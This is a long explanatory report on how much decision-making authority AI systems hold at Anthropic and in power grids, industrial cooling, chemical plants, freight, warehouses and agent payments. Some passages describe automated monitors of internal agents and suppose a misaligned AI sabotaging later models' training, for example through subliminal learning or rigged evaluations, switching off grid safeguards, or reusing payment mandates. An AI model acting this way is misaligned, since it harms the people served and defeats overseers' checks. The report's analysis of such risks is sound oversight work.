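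"Leads" also doesn't mean that a person approves each action. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent around 50 of the most worrying to people. The monitors may well stop serious mistakes, but their approval doesn't count as a person's, so much of this work is at step 3 or 4 of the four-step scale, depending on how closely researchers follow their own agents.

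An outside assessment suggests that AI is speeding up model development at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to the company's staff and internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

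Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People tend to overestimate such gains, but Amdahl's law suggests that even a gain this large could be consistent with a smaller speedup for the company as a whole. Staff can finish their own tasks many times faster while the company still waits for training runs, computing power and decisions about what to try next.

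METR's estimate is hard for others to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too. That concern is reasonable, though he acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests.

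A bug in a billing page can overcharge customers until someone fixes it, but a change to a model's training can alter how the model behaves wherever people use it, including in hospitals and banks that had no part in building it. A misaligned AI system that could influence the training of a later model could therefore affect those organisations without having access to them.

Such influence could also be hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them, and it also came to prefer owls, although the data contained no reference to them. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same or a closely similar base model, as is common when a developer uses its current model to prepare data for the next one. The first model didn't pass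 on the preference deliberately, and the preference was harmless, so the experiment shows a possible route, not an actual case of sabotage.

Tests are less help in developing AI models than in ordinary programming. Programmers can test whether a billing page adds up correctly, but no test can yet establish that a model has the aims its developers intended. If AI systems also write the model's evaluations and summarise the results, an error or a deliberate change may affect both the model and the evidence about it.

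People still choose the research directions at Anthropic, and according to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

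## Do AI systems control power grids and industrial plants directly?

An AI system needs a connection to industrial equipment to turn a valve or open a circuit breaker, whereas a coding agent can change a bank's trading program just by editing files. Companies seem to have not given language models this connection almost anywhere, but narrower learning systems have had it for years. These systems run cooling equipment in data centres and part of at least one chemical plant, without anyone approving each adjustment.

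### From sensors to planners

A boiler at a chemical plant might have a sensor that measures the steam pressure and an actuator, in this case a motor on the fuel valve, that changes it. A local controller connects the two. This small computer compares the pressure with a target, or setpoint, several times a second and opens the valve a little if the pressure is too low.

Operators work one layer up, using supervisory software that shows them the whole plant and lets them change setpoints. Above them, planners decide how much the plant should produce the next day. A power grid has similar layers, with local controllers in power stations and substations, operators in a control room, and planners who choose which stations should run the next day.

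Protection systems are separate from all of these. If the boiler's pressure passes a fixed limit, an independent device cuts off the fuel, whatever the setpoint is. On a grid, protective relays open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a short circuit. Most of these devices follow simple rules that engineers can test thoroughly.

In this arrangement, AI can provide a forecast, a recommendation or a direct command. A forecast of tomorrow's demand helps the planners. A recommendation suggests a new setpoint, which an operator may ignore (step 1 of the four-step scale). With a direct command, the AI system itself changes the setpoint or moves the equipment. In closed-loop control, the system also takes the measurements and makes the decision, with no person between the steps.

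Forecasts can have more influence than this ranking suggests, because other software often uses them automatically. If a learning system predicts 40,000 megawatts of demand and actual demand is 41,000, the scheduling software may start too few power stations, even though the learning system never sent a command to any of them.

### Automation that is older than modern AI

Grids have relied on closed-loop control for more than half a century. Under automatic generation control, a computer calculates every few seconds how far a region is from balance and sends corrections to power stations. In simplified form, it calculates

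ACE = ΔP + β × Δf

Here ACE is the area control error, ΔP is how far the region's exports are above schedule, Δf is how far the grid's frequency is above its target, and β converts that frequency difference into megawatts. Suppose exports are 100 megawatts too low, the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low and β is 500 megawatts per hertz. Simple arithmetic gives an error of −100 − 10 = −110 megawatts, so the region's power stations need to produce about 110 megawatts more.

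Optimal dispatch, another old technique, finds the cheapest combination of power stations that can meet demand without overloading any lines. Large US grid operators typically solve this problem every five minutes. The method is mathematical optimisation, not machine learning, although the demand forecast may come from a machine learning system.

Both techniques could count as AI under the broad definition in US law. By that standard, AI was already running much of the grid decades ago. Claims that AI "balances the grid" are therefore poor evidence of modern AI control without details of which program sends the commands.

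### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google's data-centre cooling system is the best-known case of a learning system that moved from advising staff to controlling equipment. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended changes to the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to make them. DeepMind reported a 40 percent cut in the cooling bill. By August 2018, the system was making the changes itself at several data centres, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

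*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling directly. Staff had asked for direct control because carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one with the lowest predicted use that meets its safety limits. It discards actions when its predictions of their effects are too uncertain. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Staff can switch off AI control at any time, and the site then returns to hand-written rules.

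Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent. This is less than DeepMind's 40 percent, partly because Google restricted the automatic version to a narrower range. The 30 percent is relative to the site's past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain some of it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial of a similar controller on the machinery that chills water for air conditioning at two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The comparison was better than in the earlier trial because the researchers alternated days between the new controller and the ordinary rule-based one, so both faced similar weather. The new controller cut energy use by about 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at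 the other site.

This controller had 12 things to adjust, including water temperatures and which machines to run. Every five minutes it considered 100,000 possible combinations. For each one, it predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. It rejected a combination if, for any of these quantities,

μ + α × σ > u,

where μ is the predicted value, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, α sets how cautious the controller is, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8 degrees and the prediction is 7.6, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The combination passes if α is 1, because 7.9 is below the limit, but fails if α is 2. From those that passed, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried a more uncertain one in order to learn.

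The controller always kept setpoints within their limits because it chose only from values within them, but it kept the resulting water temperature within limits only if its prediction was right. The building's own software therefore checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

Luo and colleagues call the controller's outputs "recommendations", but the building's software followed them automatically. Anyone classifying AI systems by their published descriptions could easily place this one at step 1, although it belonged at step 3 or 4.

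Researchers disagree about whether Google's data centres use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) counts them as examples, along with a Canadian system that cools the telecoms company TELUS's sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts only the two buildings in Luo and colleagues' trial, which it treats as field experiments and not a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work for DeepMind or Google, describe the trial's algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres, which supports counting the data centres too. The classification hardly affects how much authority the AI has, since a learning system adjusts the equipment in either case.

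### Chemical plants and refineries

In 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese seller of industrial control systems, reported a more demanding case. Its reinforcement-learning controller ran part of a JSR chemical plant in Japan, later owned by ENEOS Materials, for 35 days in January and February. The controller adjusted valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure enough to sell, while using as much waste heat as possible.

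Conventional controllers had not managed this well, so plant staff adjusted the valves by hand. The owner formally adopted the system in 2023 after nearly a year of further use. Yokogawa, which sells the system, reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control, but that figure covers one column, not the whole plant. The plant's ordinary alarms and emergency shutdowns presumably stayed in place.

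Operators may also come to depend on the AI. If they no longer adjust those valves every day, they may gradually lose the skill, and there was no good conventional controller to return to. Google's data centres have a much better fallback, because their hand-written rules still work.

Yokogawa has since announced that several of its "AI agents" control gas processing at a Saudi Aramco plant. These agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models that use tools.

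Oil refineries have used closed-loop optimisers since the 1970s. The usual kind, model predictive control, predicts how a unit will respond to changes in variables such as temperature and feed rate, then chooses the next few adjustments within limits set by engineers. Engineers typically build the model by changing one setting at a time and recording what happens. Because the model is fitted to data, it could be called a learning system, though its equations are usually simple enough for an engineer to inspect.

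Some newer products replace those equations with neural networks, which can represent more complicated behaviour. The US company Imubit, for example, sells an optimiser that sends setpoints to a refinery's existing controllers. Operators can normally switch these products off and continue with the older controls. Most published results come from the sellers, so the reported gains in profit or output deserve some scepticism. There seems to be no independent count of how many refineries use neural networks this way.

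### What grid operators use and test

Grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasts and advice. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). PJM, which runs the largest US grid by demand, was cautious after its own experiments and expected the technology to take time to reach its potential (PJM, 2024). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, also discussed AI mainly as an aid to operators in a 2024 white paper on real-time operations.

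The California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, is one of the clearest examples of a grid operator using language-model agents daily. It uses them to review owners' requests to take power stations or lines out of service, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that sells the system. The operator gets more than 700 new outage requests a day, which take staff about 40 hours to review.

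Each night, the agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Other agents watch critical outages or answer questions about procedures. Khuhro calls some of them autonomous, meaning that an event can start them without a person asking, but staff still decide whether to allow an outage.

This is step 1 on paper, but the agents' influence could be greater in practice. If they fail to flag two outages that would be dangerous together, someone with three minutes for each request may miss the problem too. Khuhro reports that people at an industry panel raised this concern, and the panellists proposed comparing the agents with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence.

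Other US tools are at an earlier stage. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's alarm assistant, which runs on the operator's own computers. EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, offers a similar tool for trial use (EPRI, 2026). It lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English, and this year EPRI added "basic suggested actions". EPRI says its design keeps grid data separate from the language model and eliminates hallucinations. The separation is a sensible precaution, but the claim about hallucinations is hard to accept without published tests, because a model can misdescribe correct data.

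Britain's grid operator has used a machine-learning model to forecast solar power. TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of Germany's, has developed a tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing connections in substations. TenneT's staff decide whether to use the suggestions. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, completed a report in 2024 on how machine learning could help operators who have too much data to follow.

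China's two main grid companies have built their own large AI models. China Southern Power Grid announced one in 2023, and State Grid followed in December 2024. The companies have described uses such as inspecting equipment and helping dispatchers. Their announcements are weak evidence of how much control the models have over the grid, since "intelligent dispatch" could mean anything from a chatbot to closed-loop control.

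None of these places seems to have a documented case of a language model that can issue a command to a transmission grid without a person's approval. An operator might keep such a system secret, but a company selling one would have a strong reason to advertise it. OATI is keen to promote its agents, but it emphasises that people have the final say.

### A route through engineering studies

Language models may get closer to grid equipment by helping engineers with studies than by working in control rooms. EPRI's Raphson is an assistant that creates a group of AI agents to run grid studies. An engineer sets the objective and approves a plan. The agents then set up simulations, fix problems in them and write the report. They also record what worked so that later agents can use it.

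One of the agents specialises in protection, and its listed tasks include checking whether relays would operate in the right order and updating their settings. EPRI presents this work as experimental, and the agents work with simulation software, not the relays themselves. But engineers run such studies partly to decide how to set real relays. If they copied an agent's settings into the equipment without careful checks, an AI system would have helped configure the protection meant to limit the effects of other people's mistakes.

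A bad relay setting could also go unnoticed until the fault that should trigger the relay occurs, which may take years. The best check is probably for an engineer to test the proposed settings with a separate program, using faults the agent did not choose.

### Why research is ahead of deployment

Researchers have trained machine-learning systems to run entire simulated grids. The French operator RTE has organised competitions in which programs keep a simulated network running by changing its connections. EPRI's recent competition used data from the Irish power system to test whether AI could speed up decisions about which power stations to run. Programs can fail thousands of times in such tests without cutting power to customers.

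Thapa and colleagues find a mismatch between AI security research and infrastructure. Researchers often assume that they can examine a model, test it offline and control its surroundings, but operators have old equipment, suppliers who won't reveal how their products work, and systems that must keep running. These constraints help explain why cooling was an early success. No transmission operator could sensibly let an experimental controller run the grid every other day, but Luo and colleagues could do this in a real building because ordinary controls were ready to take over and a mistake would probably only have made shoppers too warm.

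In their guidance, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which a plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's systems. An AI system can easily provide forecasts and advice this way, but some closed-loop control would be difficult. Google's cooling controller doesn't follow this design because it sends commands from the cloud, although the local checks provide some of the same protection.

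CISA and its partners also warn that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A utility could therefore acquire AI by replacing a worn-out part. The agencies' voluntary guidance advises operators to ask suppliers what AI a product contains, to insist on being able to switch it off, and to log an AI system's actions under its own identity. Such logs would make it much easier to measure what these systems do.

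The European Union's AI Act, which has legal force, doesn't prohibit fully automatic operation either. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, among other services. Once those rules apply, developers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee them. A forecasting model might fall outside this category even if grid operators relied on it every day.

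### Many small batteries, one dispatcher

An AI system could also disturb a grid without any connection to its control room. Energy suppliers and battery makers run platforms that control when household batteries and car chargers use power. Typically, machine-learning models forecast prices and demand, an optimiser makes a schedule, and ordinary software sends the commands. Owners can usually opt out or reserve some charge for a power cut, but nobody approves each command.

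These platforms are already large. In a planned test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of about 535 megawatts for two hours. The British software company Kraken has claimed to manage around 2,000 megawatts of household devices, though not all on the same grid.

Grid operators hold reserves in case a big power station or cable suddenly fails. A group of batteries could cause a similar loss if they all changed their output at once. The size of the change is

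N × f × d,

where N is the number of batteries, f is the fraction that are online and obey, and d is the change in each battery's output. Assume that each battery is discharging at 5 kilowatts and that f is 0.8. If the batteries simply stop, d is 5 kilowatts. If they start charging at full power instead, d is 10 kilowatts, because the grid loses their supply and gains their demand.

| Grid | Largest sudden loss in operators' plans | Batteries needed if they stop | Batteries needed if they start charging |
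|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1,800 MW | 450,000 | 225,000 |
| Texas | about 2,750 MW | about 690,000 | about 340,000 |
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW | 750,000 | 375,000 |

By this measure, the California test was well within what the western US grid could handle. Even if every battery had switched from discharging to charging at the same rate, the change would have been about 1,070 megawatts, and operators there plan for a sudden loss of more than 2,600 megawatts. A dispatcher with a few hundred thousand batteries on one grid could exceed the planned loss, but only if most of them were discharging at the same time. Local wires and the batteries' own settings might also limit the change.

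Operators don't always hold enough reserve for the losses in the table, because the largest loss they expect varies from hour to hour. On 9 August 2019, Britain's operator had about 1,000 megawatts of reserve. After a lightning strike, the grid lost almost 1,900 megawatts within a couple of minutes, and automatic relays cut off more than a million customers to prevent a wider blackout. Small local generators accounted for about 500 megawatts of the loss. Their protection settings reacted to the disturbance in similar ways and disconnected them without involving any AI or central dispatcher.

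A faulty forecast or a bad software update could make a battery platform cause the same kind of problem by accident, and a misaligned coding agent maintaining the dispatch software could cause it deliberately.

Adding a random delay to each device is an inexpensive way to protect the grid from many devices responding at once. If 1,800 megawatts of batteries respond at random moments over ten minutes, the grid has to absorb only about 180 megawatts a minute. British rules require new home car chargers to have such a delay, with some exceptions. The delay has to be built into the device, where the dispatcher can't change it, or an agent that controls the dispatch software could switch it off first.

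## What do AI systems decide in freight and supply chains?

Supply-chain software decides how many cartons a shop orders, which shelf a warehouse robot fetches and which street a van visits next. It issues huge numbers of these small instructions, and nobody approves them one by one. Most of this software consists of learning systems, which predict demand or prices, and optimisers, which search for the cheapest plan within set limits. More recently, companies have added language-model agents, mainly to handle emailed requests.

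### One load of shampoo

Consider an online shop that buys shampoo by the truckload and posts the bottles to customers. Practice varies between companies, but software could settle a good deal at every step:

| Step | Typical software | What it may settle without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Learning system | Expected sales, which the ordering software then uses |
| Stock order | Optimiser or fixed rule | Routine orders below a set size |
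| Price quote | Pricing model, sometimes with an agent that answers the email | A price within the freight broker's limits |
| Carrier choice | Matching program | Which approved haulier gets a routine load |
| Route | Optimiser | The sequence of stops, which the driver can usually change |
| Delivery | None in most trucks, a learning system in a few | Steering and braking |

As on a power grid, other software acts on the forecast. A simple ordering rule is

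order = F × L + S − I,

where F is forecast daily sales, L is the delivery time in days, S is a safety stock and I is the stock already held or on its way. With sales of 100 bottles a day, a ten-day delivery time, a safety stock of 200 and 500 bottles in hand, the shop orders 700. If the forecast is wrongly 150 a day, it orders 1,200. Whether the shop's software may also pay for them is a separate permission.

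Some buyers let software negotiate too. Walmart used a chatbot from the software company Pactum to bargain with suppliers of goods it doesn't resell, such as shopping trolleys. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues reported in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of 89 suppliers in a pilot and saved 1.5 percent on average. DeWitt worked for Walmart, so this is partly the company's own account.

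Walmart's staff set the acceptable terms in advance, and the chatbot could close a deal alone only within them. The 64 percent is a share of suppliers, not of spending, and companies tend to automate negotiations that are too small to justify their buyers' time. There seems to be no independent estimate of how much spending such software negotiates in 2026.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in June 2025, when its fleet was spread across more than 300 sites. Most of these robots carry shelves or packages, and software assigns their trips without a person approving them. The company also introduced DeepFleet, a set of learning systems that it said would coordinate the robots and improve their travel time by 10 percent.

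The published research supports a narrower claim. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) tested how well four models predicted robots' movements over the next 60 seconds, on seven warehouse floors that the models had not seen in training. One test concerned congestion, which the researchers defined as

(t − t₀) / t,

where t is the robots' actual travel time and t₀ is the time they would need if they could pass through one another. The best model's error on this measure was 3.4 percent. If congestion really took up 20 percent of travel time, the model would predict about 19.3 or 20.7 percent. A model that treated the floor as an image had an error of 187 percent.

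The researchers hoped eventually to use the models for more than simulation. Their experiments measured how accurately the models predicted traffic, but did not test whether using them to direct it shortened journeys. The 10 percent improvement is therefore still Amazon's own claim.

Picking up individual goods is much less automated than moving shelves. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026) reports that only a few thousand of Amazon's robots are arms that can handle goods or packages, though the company expected to more than double that number in 2026. In early 2025, an arm called Vulcan passed about 19.4 percent of requests to people because it couldn't plan the pick. It succeeded in 90.9 percent of the 5,157 picks it attempted. If it attempted all the other requests, it completed about 73 percent of the total (0.806 × 0.909).

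People therefore practise picking by hand, the fallback for automated picking, every day. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that staff at a heavily automated Amazon site in Tracy, California, still pack and load, and step in when machines fail. Moving the shelves by hand would probably be much harder than picking by hand, because Amazon designed those storage floors for robots.

Robots can also affect how fast people work without having any formal authority over them. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes research by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, partly based on records from 2016 to 2019. Robotic centres had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77 percent more non-severe injuries. Faster work seems to have contributed to the increase in non-severe injuries, which suggests that the robots partly set the pace.

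Language models have a smaller role in the warehouses. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents Eluna as an agent that helps human operators make decisions, which is step 1 of the four-step scale. Amazon announced Eluna alongside Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms that the company had stopped using by February 2026. In June, Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Amazon stopped using Blue Jay so soon that there is good reason to wait for evidence of regular use before counting a new robot.

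### A million quotes

C.H. Robinson, a large US freight broker, arranges transport between companies with goods to move and hauliers with trucks. When a customer emails to ask the price of shipping a load, one of its AI agents can reply with a quote in 32 seconds. By 2025, the company claimed to have automated more than 3 million shipping tasks, including more than 1 million quotes. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* reports that AI had also processed 1 million orders. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* gives a higher count of 1.5 million quotes.

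The company's more recent figures are vaguer. In slides from May 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) claimed "hundreds" of agents and "millions" of tasks, compared with just over 30 agents the year before. The number of agents means little because it depends on how the company divides up the work.

These totals should be compared with C.H. Robinson's overall volume. In its standard description of itself in 2025, the company reported about 37 million shipments a year. If each shipment involved ten tasks, that would be 370 million tasks, and the 3 million automated ones would be less than 1 percent of a single year's work. If one quote in ten led to a shipment, a million quotes would produce 100,000 shipments, or about 0.3 percent of a year's total. Both ratios are only illustrative, but the company would know the real ones.

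Even if AI systems produce a high share of quotes, they might have little authority. The customer can refuse a quote and may have asked five brokers to price the same load. The broker's staff can also limit the prices the software can quote, and a single bad quote costs little.

Systematic errors are more serious. If the pricing model set every quote $40 too low and customers accepted 100,000 quotes, the broker would lose $4 million. The real loss would probably be larger, because low prices attract more customers.

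Some of C.H. Robinson's other agents may have more authority. The company reports automated appointments at 42,000 locations, and each appointment commits a truck and a warehouse to a set time. In January, C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that it had automated 95 percent of checks on missed pickups for trucks that carry several customers' freight. The agents find out why a truck didn't arrive, which requires no authority, but they also determine how to keep the freight moving. That could mean rebooking it or only advising an employee to do so.

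C.H. Robinson also depends on an outside supplier for part of this work, since it built its email automation with Microsoft's AI service.

### Routes, ports and driverless trucks

UPS's routing system, ORION, gives each of the company's 55,000 US drivers a daily route, according to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. A driver with 120 stops could make them in 120! orders, a 199-digit number, so ORION searches for a good route without checking them all. It is mainly an optimiser, although UPS also describes it as using AI and machine learning.

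UPS claims that its routing software, ORION, saves about 100 million miles a year. This is plausible, because Supply Chain Dive reports an original saving of eight miles a day per driver, and 8 × 55,000 drivers × 250 working days is 110 million. By mid-2021, 97 percent of the vans that use ORION had a version that changes routes during the day. Some years ago, UPS's Jack Levis told the mapping company Esri that a person still chose the driver and vehicle for each package. UPS appears not to have published a more recent account of who makes that choice, so these figures are a weak guide to how much ORION decides in 2026.

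At automated ports, software decides where to stack each container, and cranes or driverless vehicles move it there. People often still control the most delicate lifts, sometimes remotely. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021) counted 53 automated terminals, which had about 4 percent of the world's container capacity. Ports have opened more since then, especially in China, so the share is probably higher in 2026. Labour agreements can limit the software's authority as effectively as technical problems can. The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf coasts, for example, bars fully automated equipment until 2030.

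Driverless trucks have great authority but carry very little freight. The software steers and brakes at step 4, because no remote supervisor could reliably prevent a crash at motorway speeds. The US company Aurora had five driverless trucks in regular service in late 2025, according to Trucking Dive. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Aurora had 25 trucks operating by late July 2026, though the truck maker Paccar still wanted people in its trucks' cabs. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

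Aurora's revenue was $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026), or $12 million at an annual rate. That is roughly 0.001 percent of the US trucking industry's revenue, which the American Trucking Associations put at $906 billion in 2024. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* reports that the company aims to have 1,000 trucks by the end of 2027 and 30,000 in 2030. Even 30,000 would be about 1 percent of the roughly 3 million heavy trucks in the United States, though each could work longer hours than a human driver.

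Driverless trucks have no one to do a driver's other jobs. For example, US rules require a driver to place warning triangles around a truck that has stopped on the hard shoulder. The regulator recently let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Drivers' and safety groups objected, partly because companies had released little information about the technology.

### How errors spread

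One company's forecasting error becomes the next company's order. Supply-chain researchers call the growing swings in orders the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, analysed a shop that forecasts demand by averaging its sales over the last p periods and waits L periods for delivery. If sales in different periods are unrelated, the variance of its orders is at least

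1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of its sales. With p = 4 and L = 2, that is 2.5 times. If a wholesaler forecasts from the shop's orders in the same way, the minimum for its own orders is 2.5², or 6.25 times. If the shop shares its sales data with the wholesaler, the minimum falls to 5.

Sharing data makes supply chains steadier, as long as the data are right. If a shop and its wholesaler rely on the same faulty forecast, the wholesaler no longer has a separate estimate that might reveal the mistake. A model used by many competing shops could also make them all over-order the same product in the same week, much as similar trading programs can all sell at once.

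The less stock a shop holds, the less time it has to notice a fall in deliveries before it runs out. If a shop has enough stock for d days and deliveries fall by a fraction f, it runs out after d / f days. With deliveries down 40 percent, two days' worth of lettuce lasts five days, while 20 days' worth of tinned soup lasts 50. Good forecasts help shops hold less stock, which saves money and reduces waste but makes a bad forecast or an outage more damaging.

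A few software suppliers serve much of the industry. Blue Yonder sells forecasting, ordering and warehouse software to more than 3,000 customers, including several rival British supermarkets, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. The security news site GBHackers reports that Blue Yonder's customers include 76 of the world's top 100 retailers.

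### The Blue Yonder outage

On 21 November 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted systems that Blue Yonder ran for its customers. The supermarket chain Morrisons switched to manual ordering, but many of its shops still ran short of fruit and vegetables, The Stack reported. Software must normally have placed at least some of the chain's orders.

Starbucks lost the system that manages baristas' schedules and hours. Five days after the outage began, it could process payroll again, but managers across North America were still using manual workarounds, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. Sainsbury's restored its services while Morrisons was still relying on backup systems, according to teiss' *Major Companies Recover from Blue Yonder Ransomware Attack*. SupplyChain360 later reported that several customers had resumed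 operations and others had not. The five-day recovery time applies only to Starbucks' payroll, and it is unclear when Morrisons stopped ordering by hand.

Tesco, DHL and the US grocer Wegmans said the attack hadn't affected them, although ITPro lists Tesco and DHL as Blue Yonder customers. A supplier's customer list can therefore exaggerate how many companies would fail together. That number depends on how many of them use the same hosted service and can't work without it.

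The attackers caused this failure, and no AI system made a bad decision. The failure was obvious within hours, whereas a run of bad forecasts might take longer to notice.

### Counting shipments instead of tasks

Governments and trade associations publish freight tonnage and revenue, and listed companies have to report their finances. These figures show that driverless trucks are still a tiny part of American freight, but they don't show whether a person or an AI system approved an order, a price or a choice of haulier. To learn that, outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own counts of tasks and agents.

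A more useful measure would be the share of freight, by value, for which nobody approved a given decision:

A = Σ(vᵢ × aᵢ) / Σvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of shipment i, and aᵢ is 1 if software made the decision without approval and 0 if a person approved it. If software alone chooses the haulier for 900 parcels worth $50 each, and people approve the choice for 100 truckloads worth $50,000 each, then software decides 90 percent of the shipments but only 0.9 percent of the total value.

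Companies could calculate this separately for stock orders, quotes, hauliers and routes, and use tonnage where value is misleading. They should also report food, fuel and medical supplies separately, because cheap medicines may matter more than expensive handbags. To measure dependence, a company could run the switch-off test at one depot for a day and record what fraction of its normal shipments staff could still send.

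## How much money can AI agents spend on their own authority?

A shop's ordering software can commit its owner to large orders of stock, but it normally buys from approved suppliers and needs separate permission to pay them. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have built ways for AI agents to pay a much wider range of shops on behalf of ordinary people. By the end of 2026, agents could make these purchases, but the best-known services still asked the user to approve each one by default, and agents accounted for a tiny share of online sales.

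### One purchase, from mandate to dispute

Worldline, a payment company, gives the example of a shopper who wants a limited-edition pair of trainers as soon as they go on sale, for less than €250. If an agent buys them with a card, the purchase might go through these steps:

1. The shopper signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy.
2. The shop and the payment companies check the agent's identity, usually with a cryptographic key.
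3. The shopper's wallet provider or card network issues a token, a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one.
4. Ordinary software compares the order with the spending limit and refuses it if the trainers cost €260.
5. The shop accepts or declines the order.
6. The shopper's bank approves the charge, and the card network settles it with the shop's bank.
7. If something goes wrong, the shopper asks for a refund or disputes the charge.

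Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of shared rules for many of these steps. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the user signs mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary code performs all the checks.

AP2 uses one mandate to show the shop what the agent may buy and another to show the payment companies what the agent may pay. Both contain a code calculated from the shop's signed order, so an agent can't get approval for trainers and then use it to pay for a television.

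### Approving each purchase or setting limits in advance

AP2 has two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees and approves the final order, which is step 2 of the four-step scale. In the autonomous mode, the user signs a standing mandate with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs the final order with its own key. This is usually step 4, because nobody is watching when the agent buys. AP2 recommends that a standing mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

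A standing mandate limits an agent only through the terms it includes. If it specifies a shop and a maximum price but no size, the agent can buy trainers that don't fit.

One of AP2's rules also relies on the agent to behave well. After presenting a standing mandate, the agent must not present another unless it has received a rejection. The rule is meant to stop the agent from using one mandate for several orders, but a misaligned agent could show the same mandate to two shops at once. A wallet provider that kept track of earlier payments could refuse the second payment.

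ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for some US subscribers, requires users to approve each purchase. They review the items, total and card, then confirm with a fingerprint or face scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI expects to eventually let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time.

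Walmart's planned agent profiles require approval for purchases by default, but customers can let an agent spend up to a cap without it. Media News' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as example caps and may still ask for approval of purchases below the cap.

Visa, which sells payment services for agents, has published test results that support this caution. It gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who hadn't mentioned every requirement. The models failed 42.8 percent of the runs, and 54 percent of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So in about 23 percent of all runs (0.428 × 0.54), a model bought something without establishing that it suited the customer. The test covered the choice of product, not the payment.

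### Who can stop or reverse a payment

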